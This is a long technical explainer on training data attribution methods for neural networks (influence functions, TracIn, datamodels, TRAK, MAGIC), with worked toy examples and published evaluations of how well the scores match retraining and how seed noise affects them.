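Let L(w) be the average loss over the training set and ŵ the weights that minimise it. Now give the training example z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

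L(w) + ε ℓ(z, w)

and call the new solution ŵ(ε). Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z altogether.

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The new weights therefore satisfy

∇L(ŵ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, ŵ(ε)) = 0

Call the shift in the weights Δ = ŵ(ε) − ŵ. When ε is small the shift is small too, so we can approximate each gradient at the new weights by its value at the old weights plus its rate of change times Δ. For the average loss, that rate of change is the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The condition becomes

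∇L(ŵ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, ŵ) + H Δ + ε ∇²ℓ(z, ŵ) Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero, because ŵ minimised the average loss. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so we drop it. Multiplying what remains by the inverse of the Hessian gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, ŵ)

Per unit of extra weight on z, then, the weights move by minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. The chain rule turns this into an effect on the test example. The test loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

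influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′, ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, ŵ)

Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated leave-one-out effect.

In the formula, the gradient for z measures how strongly that example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian measures how far the weights move in response. They move less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and more where it is nearly flat. The gradient for z′ measures how much this movement affects the prediction being explained.

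Koh and Liang use the same reasoning to estimate the effect of changing an example rather than removing it. They replace the gradient for z with the difference between the gradients of the altered and original versions. An analyst could use this to estimate the effect of painting the snow out of one wolf photograph.

### Four numbers and a threshold

Suppose a classifier has one weight, a threshold w, and flags any value above it. Training chooses the w that minimises the average of ½(w − z)² over the training values z, which is their mean. If the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, w is 4, so the classifier doesn't flag a test value of 3. If we remove the 10 and retrain, w falls to 2 and the classifier flags the 3.

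The influence function estimate starts with the gradient of ½(w − z)², which is w − z, or 4 − 10 = −6 for the 10. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The threshold therefore moves at a rate of −1 × (−6) = 6 per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 means ε = −1/4, so the predicted shift is −1.5 and the predicted threshold is 2.5. The test value of 3 originally exceeded the threshold by 3 − 4 = −1. By the chain rule, this margin rises by as much as the threshold falls, so the influence function predicts a margin of 0.5, while retraining gives 1. Both are positive, so both change the classification of the 3. The two methods would classify a test value of 2.2 differently, because it is below the predicted threshold of 2.5 but above the retrained threshold of 2.

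The error comes from the term we dropped. Without the 10, the loss has only three of its four parts, so its curvature is 3/4 rather than 1. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2, the exact shift. For the mean of n values, the estimate always falls short of the true shift by a fraction 1/n, which is 1/4 here and 1/1,000 with 1,000 values.

If the 10 was a typing error for 1, we would want to correct it rather than remove it. The formula for altered examples predicts a threshold of 1.75, and retraining on 1, 2, 3 and 1 gives the same result. The estimate is exact this time because the number of examples, and therefore the curvature, hasn't changed.

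### What the formula assumes

The mean satisfies two assumptions that neural networks usually break. The loss has to be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, and training has to reach that point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, long flat stretches and directions in which it curves downwards. Where it is almost flat, inverting the Hessian is like dividing by almost zero, so the estimated shift becomes very large. Where the loss curves downwards, the shift has the wrong sign. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches any minimum, so the term that we set to zero isn't zero.

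The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H + λI replaces H (I is the identity matrix). This has the same effect as penalizing changes to the weights. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the analyst's choice of λ can change the answer. In the four-number case, λ = 1 would double the curvature and halve the predicted shift. The predicted threshold would fall only to 3.25, and the influence function would wrongly predict that the classification of the 3 stays the same.

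The Hessian's size is another problem. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, and inverting it takes far more work than storing it. Koh and Liang never write it out. They approximate H⁻¹∇ℓ(z′, ŵ) through repeated small corrections, each of which multiplies the Hessian for one training example by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient does. They run this approximation once for each test example, then compute each training example's score with a single dot product. On MNIST they needed 10 repeats of 5,000 corrections, fewer in total than the number of training images. These estimates work well for simple models but can be poor for deep networks, which is one reason researchers have looked for alternatives.

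### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that measures what each example did during training, rather than what would have happened without it. Suppose each training step uses one example. The step slightly changes the loss on the test example, and TracIn credits that change to the training example used. Over the whole run, the credits add up exactly to the fall in that loss between the random starting weights and the finished classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues call TracIn the counterpart of Integrated Gradients, which divides an output among the pixels of a picture in much the same way.

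Measuring the test loss after every step would be slow, and the analyst would have to choose the test example before training began. So Garima and colleagues use an approximation. After a small step on z with learning rate η, the loss on z′ falls by roughly

η ∇ℓ(z, w) · ∇ℓ(z′, w)

The dot product is positive if the change in the weights that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′. When a step uses a batch of examples, each gets its share of the total. The practical version adds up these products over a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

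TracIn(z, z′) ≈ Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(z, wₖ) · ∇ℓ(z′, wₖ)

In the toy husky classifier, a single training step raised the "wolf" total of the husky in the snow from 0 to 0.25, and the credits divide this increase among the training photographs. Suppose there were 40 photographs, half of them of wolves. Each photograph of a wolf in snow with a wolf's face raised both the snow weight and the face weight by 0.0125. The husky's total is the snow weight minus the face weight, so these changes cancel and the photograph gets no credit. Photographs of huskies on bare ground with husky faces get none either. The entire 0.25 goes to the ten photographs with misleading faces, which get 0.025 each. Five show wolves in snow that look like huskies. The other five show huskies on bare ground that look like wolves, and few people would guess that these helped cause another husky to be classified as a wolf.

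TracIn does not require an inverse Hessian, convexity or a converged network. It requires computing one gradient per training example at each checkpoint and storing the checkpoints. Using only a few checkpoints treats the weights as constant between them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this may make the scores less accurate.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained a network on the set and used TracIn to look for the mislabelled pictures. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. They advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is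 falling steadily, because the gradients are tiny once it levels off. To reduce computation on ImageNet, they used three checkpoints and only the network's last layer. This leaves out any effect an example had on the earlier layers, where a network learns most of its features.

Garima and colleagues consider leave-one-out effects inferior when the training set contains duplicate examples. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it. But these credits describe only the run that took place, so they don't measure whether one copy would have had a larger effect if the other had been missing.

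### Learning from many retrained networks

*Datamodels* returns to retraining but gets information about every example from every run. The procedure is to pick a random half of the training set, train a network on it, and record the network's output on the test photograph. After many repetitions, a linear regression predicts the output from a list of the examples that were present:

output ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

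Here sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the training set and 0 otherwise, and the coefficient θᵢ is the example's score. The regression uses no information about what the pictures show. For the output, the researchers chose the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, which contains more information than whether the prediction was correct.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so the regression must estimate 50,000 coefficients for each test photograph. The researchers trained 300,000 networks on half-size training sets. This takes about a week at their rate of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the same networks can be used for every test photograph. They also added a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, because they expected each prediction to depend on only a few training examples. Without the penalty,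 the regression made worse predictions using 300,000 networks than it did with the penalty using 10,000.

In the example of the two cats and the dog, a linear model correctly shows that both cats matter, but it predicts the wrong scores. If a coin toss decides whether each example is present, the best-fitting coefficients are 1/2 for each cat and 0 for the dog, and the constant is 1/4. The cats have positive coefficients because many of the random training sets contain only one of them. But the model predicts a score of 0.25 with no cats, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true scores are 0, 1 and 1. The model adds the same amount for each cat, so it cannot represent the fact that a second cat makes no difference.

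Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a simpler relative of this method, by Feldman and Zhang, which compares the average result of networks trained with an example to the average result of networks trained without it. For CIFAR-10, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Both methods average over many networks, so their scores describe what a training procedure tends to produce, not how any one network produced its prediction.

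### Turning the network into a simpler model

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to match the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. It treats a neural network as if it were a logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues used for wolves and huskies, because statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving one training example out of a logistic regression.

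TRAK assumes that, near the trained weights, the network's output changes linearly with the weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression in which each photograph's features are its gradient, with one number per weight. A network with ten million weights would have ten million features per photograph, which is too many for the formula because it requires inverting a matrix that grows with the number of features. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. The formula depends only on the dot products between gradients, and a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this random projection is very likely to preserve them approximately.

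TRAK reduces noise in its last two steps. It averages the results over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and then shrinks all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest become zero.

In the formula, each training example's score includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. A photograph that the network classifies correctly with near certainty therefore scores close to zero. The original formula also divides by a correction for the curvature lost when an example is removed. For the four numbers, the corresponding correction is the 3/4 that changed the predicted threshold from 2.5 to the correct 2. Park and colleagues leave this correction out because it made little difference in their tests, as expected with thousands of training examples. They report that TRAK matched the accuracy of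 datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computing on average.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Influence functions avoid the details of training by assuming that it ends at the minimum of a convex loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops that assumption and differentiates the training run itself. Every training step is arithmetic, so in principle one can calculate how the final test loss depends on any number that went into the run. *MAGIC* calculates this for importance weights, one per training example. Each weight starts at 1 and multiplies its example's gradient whenever training uses that example.

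The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with how the test loss depends on the final weights. It reloads the weights and the batch of examples from the last training step, and works out how the importance of each example in that step's update affected the test loss. It then works out how the test loss depends on the weights before that step, and repeats the process for each earlier step. Adding up each example's contributions over all the steps gives the exact influence function for that run, without inverting a Hessian or choosing a damping value.

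Only the slope is exact, however. To predict the effect of removing an example, MAGIC still extends a straight line from an importance of 1 to an importance of 0. For the four numbers, the slope is again 1.5, so MAGIC would also predict a threshold of 2.5. The same limitation appears on a larger scale in Ilyas and Engstrom's results, where the predictions are almost perfect when 1% of the data is removed and get worse as the fraction rises to 20%.

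The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the importance weights changes the slopes only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the calculation from there, but the scores then leave out the examples' influence during those early steps. The calculation also keeps the seed fixed, so the scores apply to one particular network.

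In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the network once does. For a single CIFAR-10 photograph, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC, a method that approximates the Hessian, each took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC has to start again for every new test photograph, while the other two take little extra time for each additional one. MAGIC is therefore the fastest of the three for investigating one strange prediction, but likely the slowest for checking a thousand.

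### Why similar examples may have little influence

Finding the training examples that most resemble the test input is quicker and easier than using any of these methods, but those examples may not be the cause of the prediction. In the four-number classifier, the training value 3 is identical to the test value. Removing it moves the threshold from 4 to about 4.33, the smallest change any removal makes, and the prediction stays the same. The training value 10 is the least like the test value, and it is the only one whose removal changes the prediction.

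The husky classifier gives equally odd results. A wolf in snow with a husky's face has the same two features as the husky in the snow, and its TracIn credit is 0.025. A husky on bare ground with a wolf's face differs on both features but has the same credit.

Koh and Liang showed how influence differs from similarity in logistic regression. The dot product of two inputs is a common measure of their similarity, and the influence formula contains it along with two other terms. The first measures how badly the classifier does on the training example, which matters because an example it already gets right with confidence has little effect on the weights. The second is the inverse Hessian, which reflects how strongly the rest of the training set limits that effect.

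"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested the effect of including the Hessian on a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian, every training 7 would appear to help the classifier recognize a test 7, and every training 1 would appear to hurt. With the Hessian, many of the harmful training images were 7s. One of them was so different from the test image, by the classifier's measure, that training on it made the classifier rate the test image as less likely to be a 7.

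How closely influence follows similarity also depends on the classifier. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training photographs of each, and chose a test photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. The first classifier compared raw pixels. Training photographs far from the test photograph in pixel distance had almost no influence, while nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. The second was an Inception network with only its top layer retrained. Here influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training photographs were of dogs. The network also represented these dogs very differently from the fish, so a better measure of similarity would not have found them. Training on a dog can help classify a fish because it moves the boundary between the classes, which may put the fish more safely on the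 correct side.

Still, similarity and influence often overlap. In *Datamodels*, the training photographs with the largest coefficients consistently looked like the test photograph. Those with large positive coefficients tended to be of the same class, and those with large negative ones of a different class. *Datamodels* also used the coefficients to find test photographs with near-copies in the training set. Although influential photographs tend to be similar, it doesn't follow that similar photographs are influential. The two stored cats are the closest matches to the new cat in the training set, but removing either one changes nothing.

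## Whether attribution scores match what retraining shows

The most direct way to check an attribution score is to retrain without the example and compare the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. After repeating this for many examples, researchers usually summarise the match between predicted and actual changes with a correlation. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the predicted and actual changes fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and the Spearman correlation is 1 when the examples have the same order in both. Either is close to 0 when the predicted and actual changes are unrelated.

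Koh and Liang ran this check on logistic regression first, because the assumptions behind the influence function formula hold for that model. They picked a handwritten digit that their MNIST classifier got wrong, found the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the classifier with each one removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on the misclassified digit matched closely.

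Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The method's assumptions failed for this network, so they had to add damping. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. However, they tested only the 100 training digits with the highest scores, and for each one they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps without that digit, rather than retraining from scratch.

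In a third test, on a support vector machine, the influence function overestimated the changes considerably. This classifier's loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The second derivative is zero along each line, so it gives no information about how close an example is to the corner. When Koh and Liang rounded the corner slightly for the calculation, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95.

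### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, each described by four measurements. Their network was small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly, which ruled out error from approximating the inverse. With a single hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 when they trained without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, and without it the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, and it dropped considerably in a network eight layers deep.

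Basu and colleagues also repeated the test on the small MNIST network. With weight decay, the scores of the 100 highest-ranked training digits again agreed with retraining, but the agreement was much weaker for digits around the 30th percentile of the scores. Agreement also varied with the prediction being explained. Even for the highest-ranked training digits, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 for one test digit to 0.38 for another.

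Attribution scores matched retraining less closely for deeper networks. For the MNIST test digit with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 with the small network, 0.51 with LeNet (44,000 weights) and 0.22 with ResNet-50 (50 layers). On CIFAR-10 it was 0.69 with LeNet and 0.36 with ResNet-50, and for a photograph with a typical loss it was only 0.09 with ResNet-50. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlation, since three of the five networks trained on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it.

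On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues chose two test photographs at random. For each, they removed the 50 highest-scoring training photographs one at a time and retrained the network. The correlation between the scores and the resulting changes in loss was below 0.15 for both test photographs. But retraining was a poor standard here, because it changed the loss even when nothing was removed. After two more passes through the full training data, the original network's loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one photograph out of more than a million could easily have a smaller effect. The low correlations might therefore mean that the scores were wrong, or that the changes they were supposed to predict were mostly noise. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of photographs instead.

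### Rechecking the Iris result

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Their experiment differed from the original in that they calculated influence for, and retrained, only the last layer. With the other layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression, so we would expect depth to matter less. They did confirm that weight decay helps on Iris.

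On larger networks, Epifano and colleagues got results as poor as those of Basu and colleagues. Only a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST gave a significant correlation, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of weights grew. They suspected that the test was at fault rather than the scores, and as evidence showed two cases with the same Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates followed the actual changes closely apart from their scale, while in the other they were far off. During retraining, the loss on the test example settled smoothly for Iris but jumped around for MNIST, as if the network had left the minimum where it started. The influence function formula assumes that the network stays near that minimum.

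Epifano and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown the explanations to be inaccurate. That is fair, but a faulty test can't show that they are accurate either, and anyone who relies on a score needs evidence that it is accurate. That evidence is harder to get with larger datasets. One flower is 1/150 of Iris, while one digit is 1/60,000 of MNIST, so the effect researchers are trying to measure becomes tiny.

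### Five sources of mismatch

A different reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They accepted that influence functions predict retraining badly in neural networks and set out to find why. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Full retraining starts from the original random weights, but an influence function describes a small movement away from the trained ones. With a strictly convex loss both lead to the same minimum. In a neural network they can lead to different ones.
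2. The proximity gap. Ordinary retraining doesn't include the penalty that damping puts on moving away from the trained weights.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, further training without the example also improves the fit to all the other examples.
4. The linearisation error. An influence function extends a straight line from a tiny change to a complete removal.
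5. The solver error. For large networks, analysts can only approximate the calculation that involves the inverse Hessian.

The classifier with one threshold and four training values, 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows how the non-convergence gap arises. Suppose training had stopped early, with the threshold at 5 instead of 4. If we remove the 10 and train to the end, the threshold falls by 3, to 2. Finishing training on all four values would have lowered it by 1 anyway, so retraining mixes this unrelated change with the effect of the removal.

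Bae and colleagues measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data, using 20 randomly chosen removals for each network. All five parts were small for logistic regression, but for neural networks the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. This held for classifying images, reconstructing images, predicting numbers and modelling language. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

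So the calculation was fairly accurate, but it was an estimate of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it, they start from the trained weights wₛ and look for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ; w), f(xᵢ; wₛ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, w) + (λ/2) ‖w − wₛ‖²

D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new prediction for a training example has moved from the old one. With the usual classification loss, including D amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The middle term removes the influence of the example z, and the last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping. The PBRF therefore describes what happens when we remove an example while keeping the network close to its current weights and predictions.

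The table gives the Spearman correlations between influence function estimates and the change in test loss, measured in three ways, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
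| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations in the first column are no better than chance. This was a hard test, since Bae and colleagues removed random training examples, most of which probably had little effect. The two kinds of retraining also give very different results. For AlexNet, the correlation is 0.58 when retraining starts from the trained weights, but there is no correlation with the other kind. Basu and colleagues had compared the two and found them close enough to use the first, which is quicker.

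### Does the PBRF explain the classifier?

The four training values show how an estimate can be close to the PBRF and far from retraining. With damping of 1, the influence function predicted a threshold of 3.25 without the 10, while retraining gave 2. For the PBRF, we minimise

½(w − 4)² − ¼ · ½(w − 10)² + ½(w − 4)²

Setting the slope to zero gives 2(w − 4) − ¼(w − 10) = 0, so w is about 3.14. The estimate of 3.25 is a good approximation.

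But only retraining shows whether the classifier would have flagged a test value of 3 if the 10 had never been in the training set. The retrained threshold is 2, so it would have. Under the PBRF, the 3 stays below the threshold, so the 10 counts as making no difference to the prediction. Without damping, the PBRF threshold would also be 2, and the 10 would count as decisive. It is odd that damping, a mathematical convenience, determines whether a training example counts as responsible for a prediction.

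Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't require exact retraining. Someone looking for mislabelled photographs needs a list with those photographs near the top, and the PBRF can provide one. They also argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining when training stopped early, because retraining then includes changes unrelated to the removed example. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the PBRF explains how training produced the classifier.

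Suppose a few photographs of wolves in snow led the husky classifier to rely on snow early in training, and the other photographs were enough to keep it doing so. Retraining without those few might produce a classifier that relies on the animal's face. The PBRF would probably give those few photographs low scores, because it starts from the finished network and uses that network's predictions as its targets, so it measures how much the finished network still depends on an example. To explain why the snow weight is 0.5 rather than 0, we need to know how training would have gone with different photographs.

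### The three choices behind a score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, generalise Bae and colleagues' point. They hold that a score has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training data, and the training process that follows. Leave-one-out retraining, influence functions and TracIn, for example, differ in both the data change and the training process. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can rank the examples differently even if neither is wrong.

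Li and colleagues used logistic regression on Fashion MNIST to separate such differences from approximation errors, with a small penalty on the weights so that the loss had a single minimum. They trained on 20,000 images until the gradient was almost exactly zero. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence, then changed one of the three choices and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders.

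| Choice they altered | Scores they compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The loss, and the class score minus the highest score of any other class | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | The loss, and the class score alone | 0.41 |
| Change to the data | Removing the example, and giving it an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Change to the data | Removing the example, and giving it an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 |
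| Training process | One training step, and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One training step, and settling into a new minimum | 0.04 |

A τ of 0.41 means that the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.04 means about 52%, which is close to chance. The lowest score, 0.04, is not strictly exact, because Li and colleagues calculated the new minimum with an inverse Hessian and damping of 0.01. Those two rankings were almost unrelated overall, but their top 50 pictures had about 19 in common, when chance would give two or three. An analyst who looks only at the most influential examples would therefore see more agreement than τ suggests.

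The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters in the husky example. If we measure only the "wolf" score, a training photograph that raises the "wolf" and "husky" scores equally can rank near the top, even though it favours neither answer. Subtracting the "husky" score gives a measure that fits the question of why the classifier answered "wolf" rather than "husky". Many studies measure the loss because it is the default.

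Li and colleagues also tried a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Changing the behaviour or the training process had similar effects. Changing how the data was altered had a much larger effect, because removing an example and giving it extra weight now produced unrelated rankings. The two scores had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of training examples, where chance would give about half. They don't discuss this figure, but the non-convergence gap would produce it. If the network was still improving, further training would lower the test loss whether they had removed the example or given it extra weight, so the example would look harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

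This way of thinking about scores makes disagreements easier to understand, but people could also use it to defend almost any method. Li and colleagues show that even a plain similarity score, which uses no labels, measures influence exactly if the change and the training process are chosen artificially enough. The change is an extra training objective that raises the output for the example, and the process is a single step on the last layer. Showing that a method accurately estimates some quantity is therefore a weak defence unless somebody wants to know that quantity. People who want to know where a classifier's behaviour came from usually have some version of retraining in mind.

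### Scoring the scores

Retraining without a single example is a noisy test for large networks, so researchers now tend to remove many at once. Park and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test, the linear datamodeling score, when they presented TRAK. They considered the alternatives unsatisfactory because inspecting the highest-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and testing whether the scores help with another task, such as finding wrong labels, gives results that depend heavily on the task.

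To calculate the linear datamodeling score for one test example, researchers draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size. They train a network on each subset and record its output on the test example. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and researchers usually average it over many test examples. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained networks are enough for a stable score.

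Adding up the scores assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Most attribution methods make the same assumption, explicitly or through their formulas, but it fails for the two identical cat photographs.

A perfect linear datamodeling score also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. One example is using the undamped influence function to predict the threshold for each of the six pairs that can be kept from the four values 1, 2, 3 and 10.

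| Values kept | Predicted threshold | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 and 10 | 5.25 | 6.5 |

Both columns put the six subsets in the same order, so the linear datamodeling score is 1. But every predicted threshold is wrong, and so are two of the predicted classifications of a test value of 3. If we keep 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, the retrained classifier flags the 3, but the influence function predicts that it won't. Epifano and colleagues made a similar complaint about Spearman correlation. A high score shows that a method is good at ranking training sets by how much they would raise an output. To say that a group of photographs caused a prediction, we also need to know whether removing them would have changed the output enough to change the prediction.

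### How close MAGIC comes

Ilyas and Engstrom used the linear datamodeling score to test MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, repeatedly dropped a random 1% of the training photographs, and predicted the loss on 50 test photographs. MAGIC's average score was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on examples of instructions and answers. There MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

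The test design partly accounts for these figures. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained each network with the original starting weights and order of examples, leaving out only some of the examples. This removed the random variation that no attribution to the data can predict. They justify this by pointing out that people often want to know how an example affected a particular model. But TRAK, one of the two methods they compared MAGIC with, averages over several trained networks to predict what training tends to produce. Some of MAGIC's lead over TRAK therefore comes from testing both on the quantity that MAGIC estimates.

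MAGIC's lead is still too large to dismiss. Its predicted losses were close to the actual losses in order and also in size, which the linear datamodeling score does not measure. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far from the right scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

MAGIC also avoids the three gaps that Bae and colleagues found to be most important. It follows the run from its original starting weights, uses no damping, and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Its remaining error comes mainly from linearisation. When Bae and colleagues retrained from the original random weights, influence functions failed to predict the result. MAGIC's success at a similar task suggests that those particular estimates were at fault, and that it is possible to predict how a network would have turned out with slightly different data. The evidence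 covers only random removals and training procedures smooth enough for the method to work. An explanation usually singles out the most influential examples, and removing 500 of those would change the network far more than removing a random 500.

### Errors that build up during training

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied a family of methods that also follow the training run but need less computation. They left an example out of a single training step, repeated the later steps as before, and compared the results with the methods' estimates. Leaving an example out of one step is a smaller change than removing it from the training set, because most training runs use each example many times.

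The biggest avoidable error came from the update rule. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that improved the estimates in all their tests. The Spearman correlation with the true effects rose from 0.12 to 0.51 for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.0001, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.00001.

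Even with the right update rule, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.84. Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response to the change as linear, an approximation that gets worse at larger learning rates. On the same convolutional network, the corrected formula reached 0.79 with a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 with a rate of 0.001. An analyst explaining an existing classifier can't change the learning rate its developers used.

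Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error without retraining. For each training example, they use the original run to calculate a quantity that indicates how far off the predicted change in the weights is likely to be. On two small networks trained on MNIST, this quantity had a Spearman correlation with the actual error of between 0.83 and 0.89. An analyst could use it to decide which scores to distrust, although nobody has yet tested it on a large network.

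The errors also accumulate from one step to the next. For examples used in the last few steps of training, the method ranked the members of each batch almost perfectly, even with a high learning rate. It did much worse for examples used near the start, because the error had the rest of the run to grow. This is a drawback for explaining a classifier like the husky one, because snow is an easy cue that a network is likely to learn early, when these estimates are least reliable.

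## Whether a data explanation survives a new seed or a dishonest contributor

In a training set of 50,000 photographs, each one counts for 1/50,000 of the average loss, so removing one barely changes any training step. A new seed keeps the same photographs but changes the starting weights and the order of examples, which changes every step. Because a neural network's loss has many minima, networks trained from two seeds can reach different ones and classify the same husky differently. An explanation that names the photographs behind an answer may therefore hold for one seed but not another.

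### One photograph against one seed

Suppose removing a photograph raises the loss on a test photograph by 0.01, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training one network with the photograph and one without it tells us almost nothing, because the difference between two such networks has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If we train n networks each way and compare the averages, the standard error of the difference is

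0.1 × √(2/n)

When n is 800, the shift of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real. Testing one photograph therefore takes 1,600 networks. The measured shift also varies, so it would still fall below the threshold in about half of experiments this size.

The number of networks needed grows with the square of the ratio between noise and effect. Testing a photograph with half the effect takes 3,200 networks each way. If ten photographs each raise the loss by 0.01 and their effects add up, testing all ten together takes only eight each way.

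Real networks can be noisier than this. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, each containing 25,000 photographs, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test photograph, the seed accounted for 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of half did.

We can use that ratio to estimate roughly how many networks it would take to detect the effect of a single photograph. If effects add up, a photograph with effect θ contributes θ²/4 to the variance between halves, because it has an even chance of being in each one. All 50,000 together contribute about 12,500θ², where θ is now an effect of average size. The variance from seeds is 3.43 times as large, so its standard deviation is about 207 times θ, compared with 10 times in the invented example. Detecting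 an average effect would therefore take about 340,000 networks each way, although the most influential photographs would need far fewer.

The ratio was much lower in two language tasks, at 0.19 for judging whether a sentence answers a question and 0.39 for predicting text from Wikipedia. Training for both tasks began from an existing language model instead of random weights, which probably explains much of the difference.

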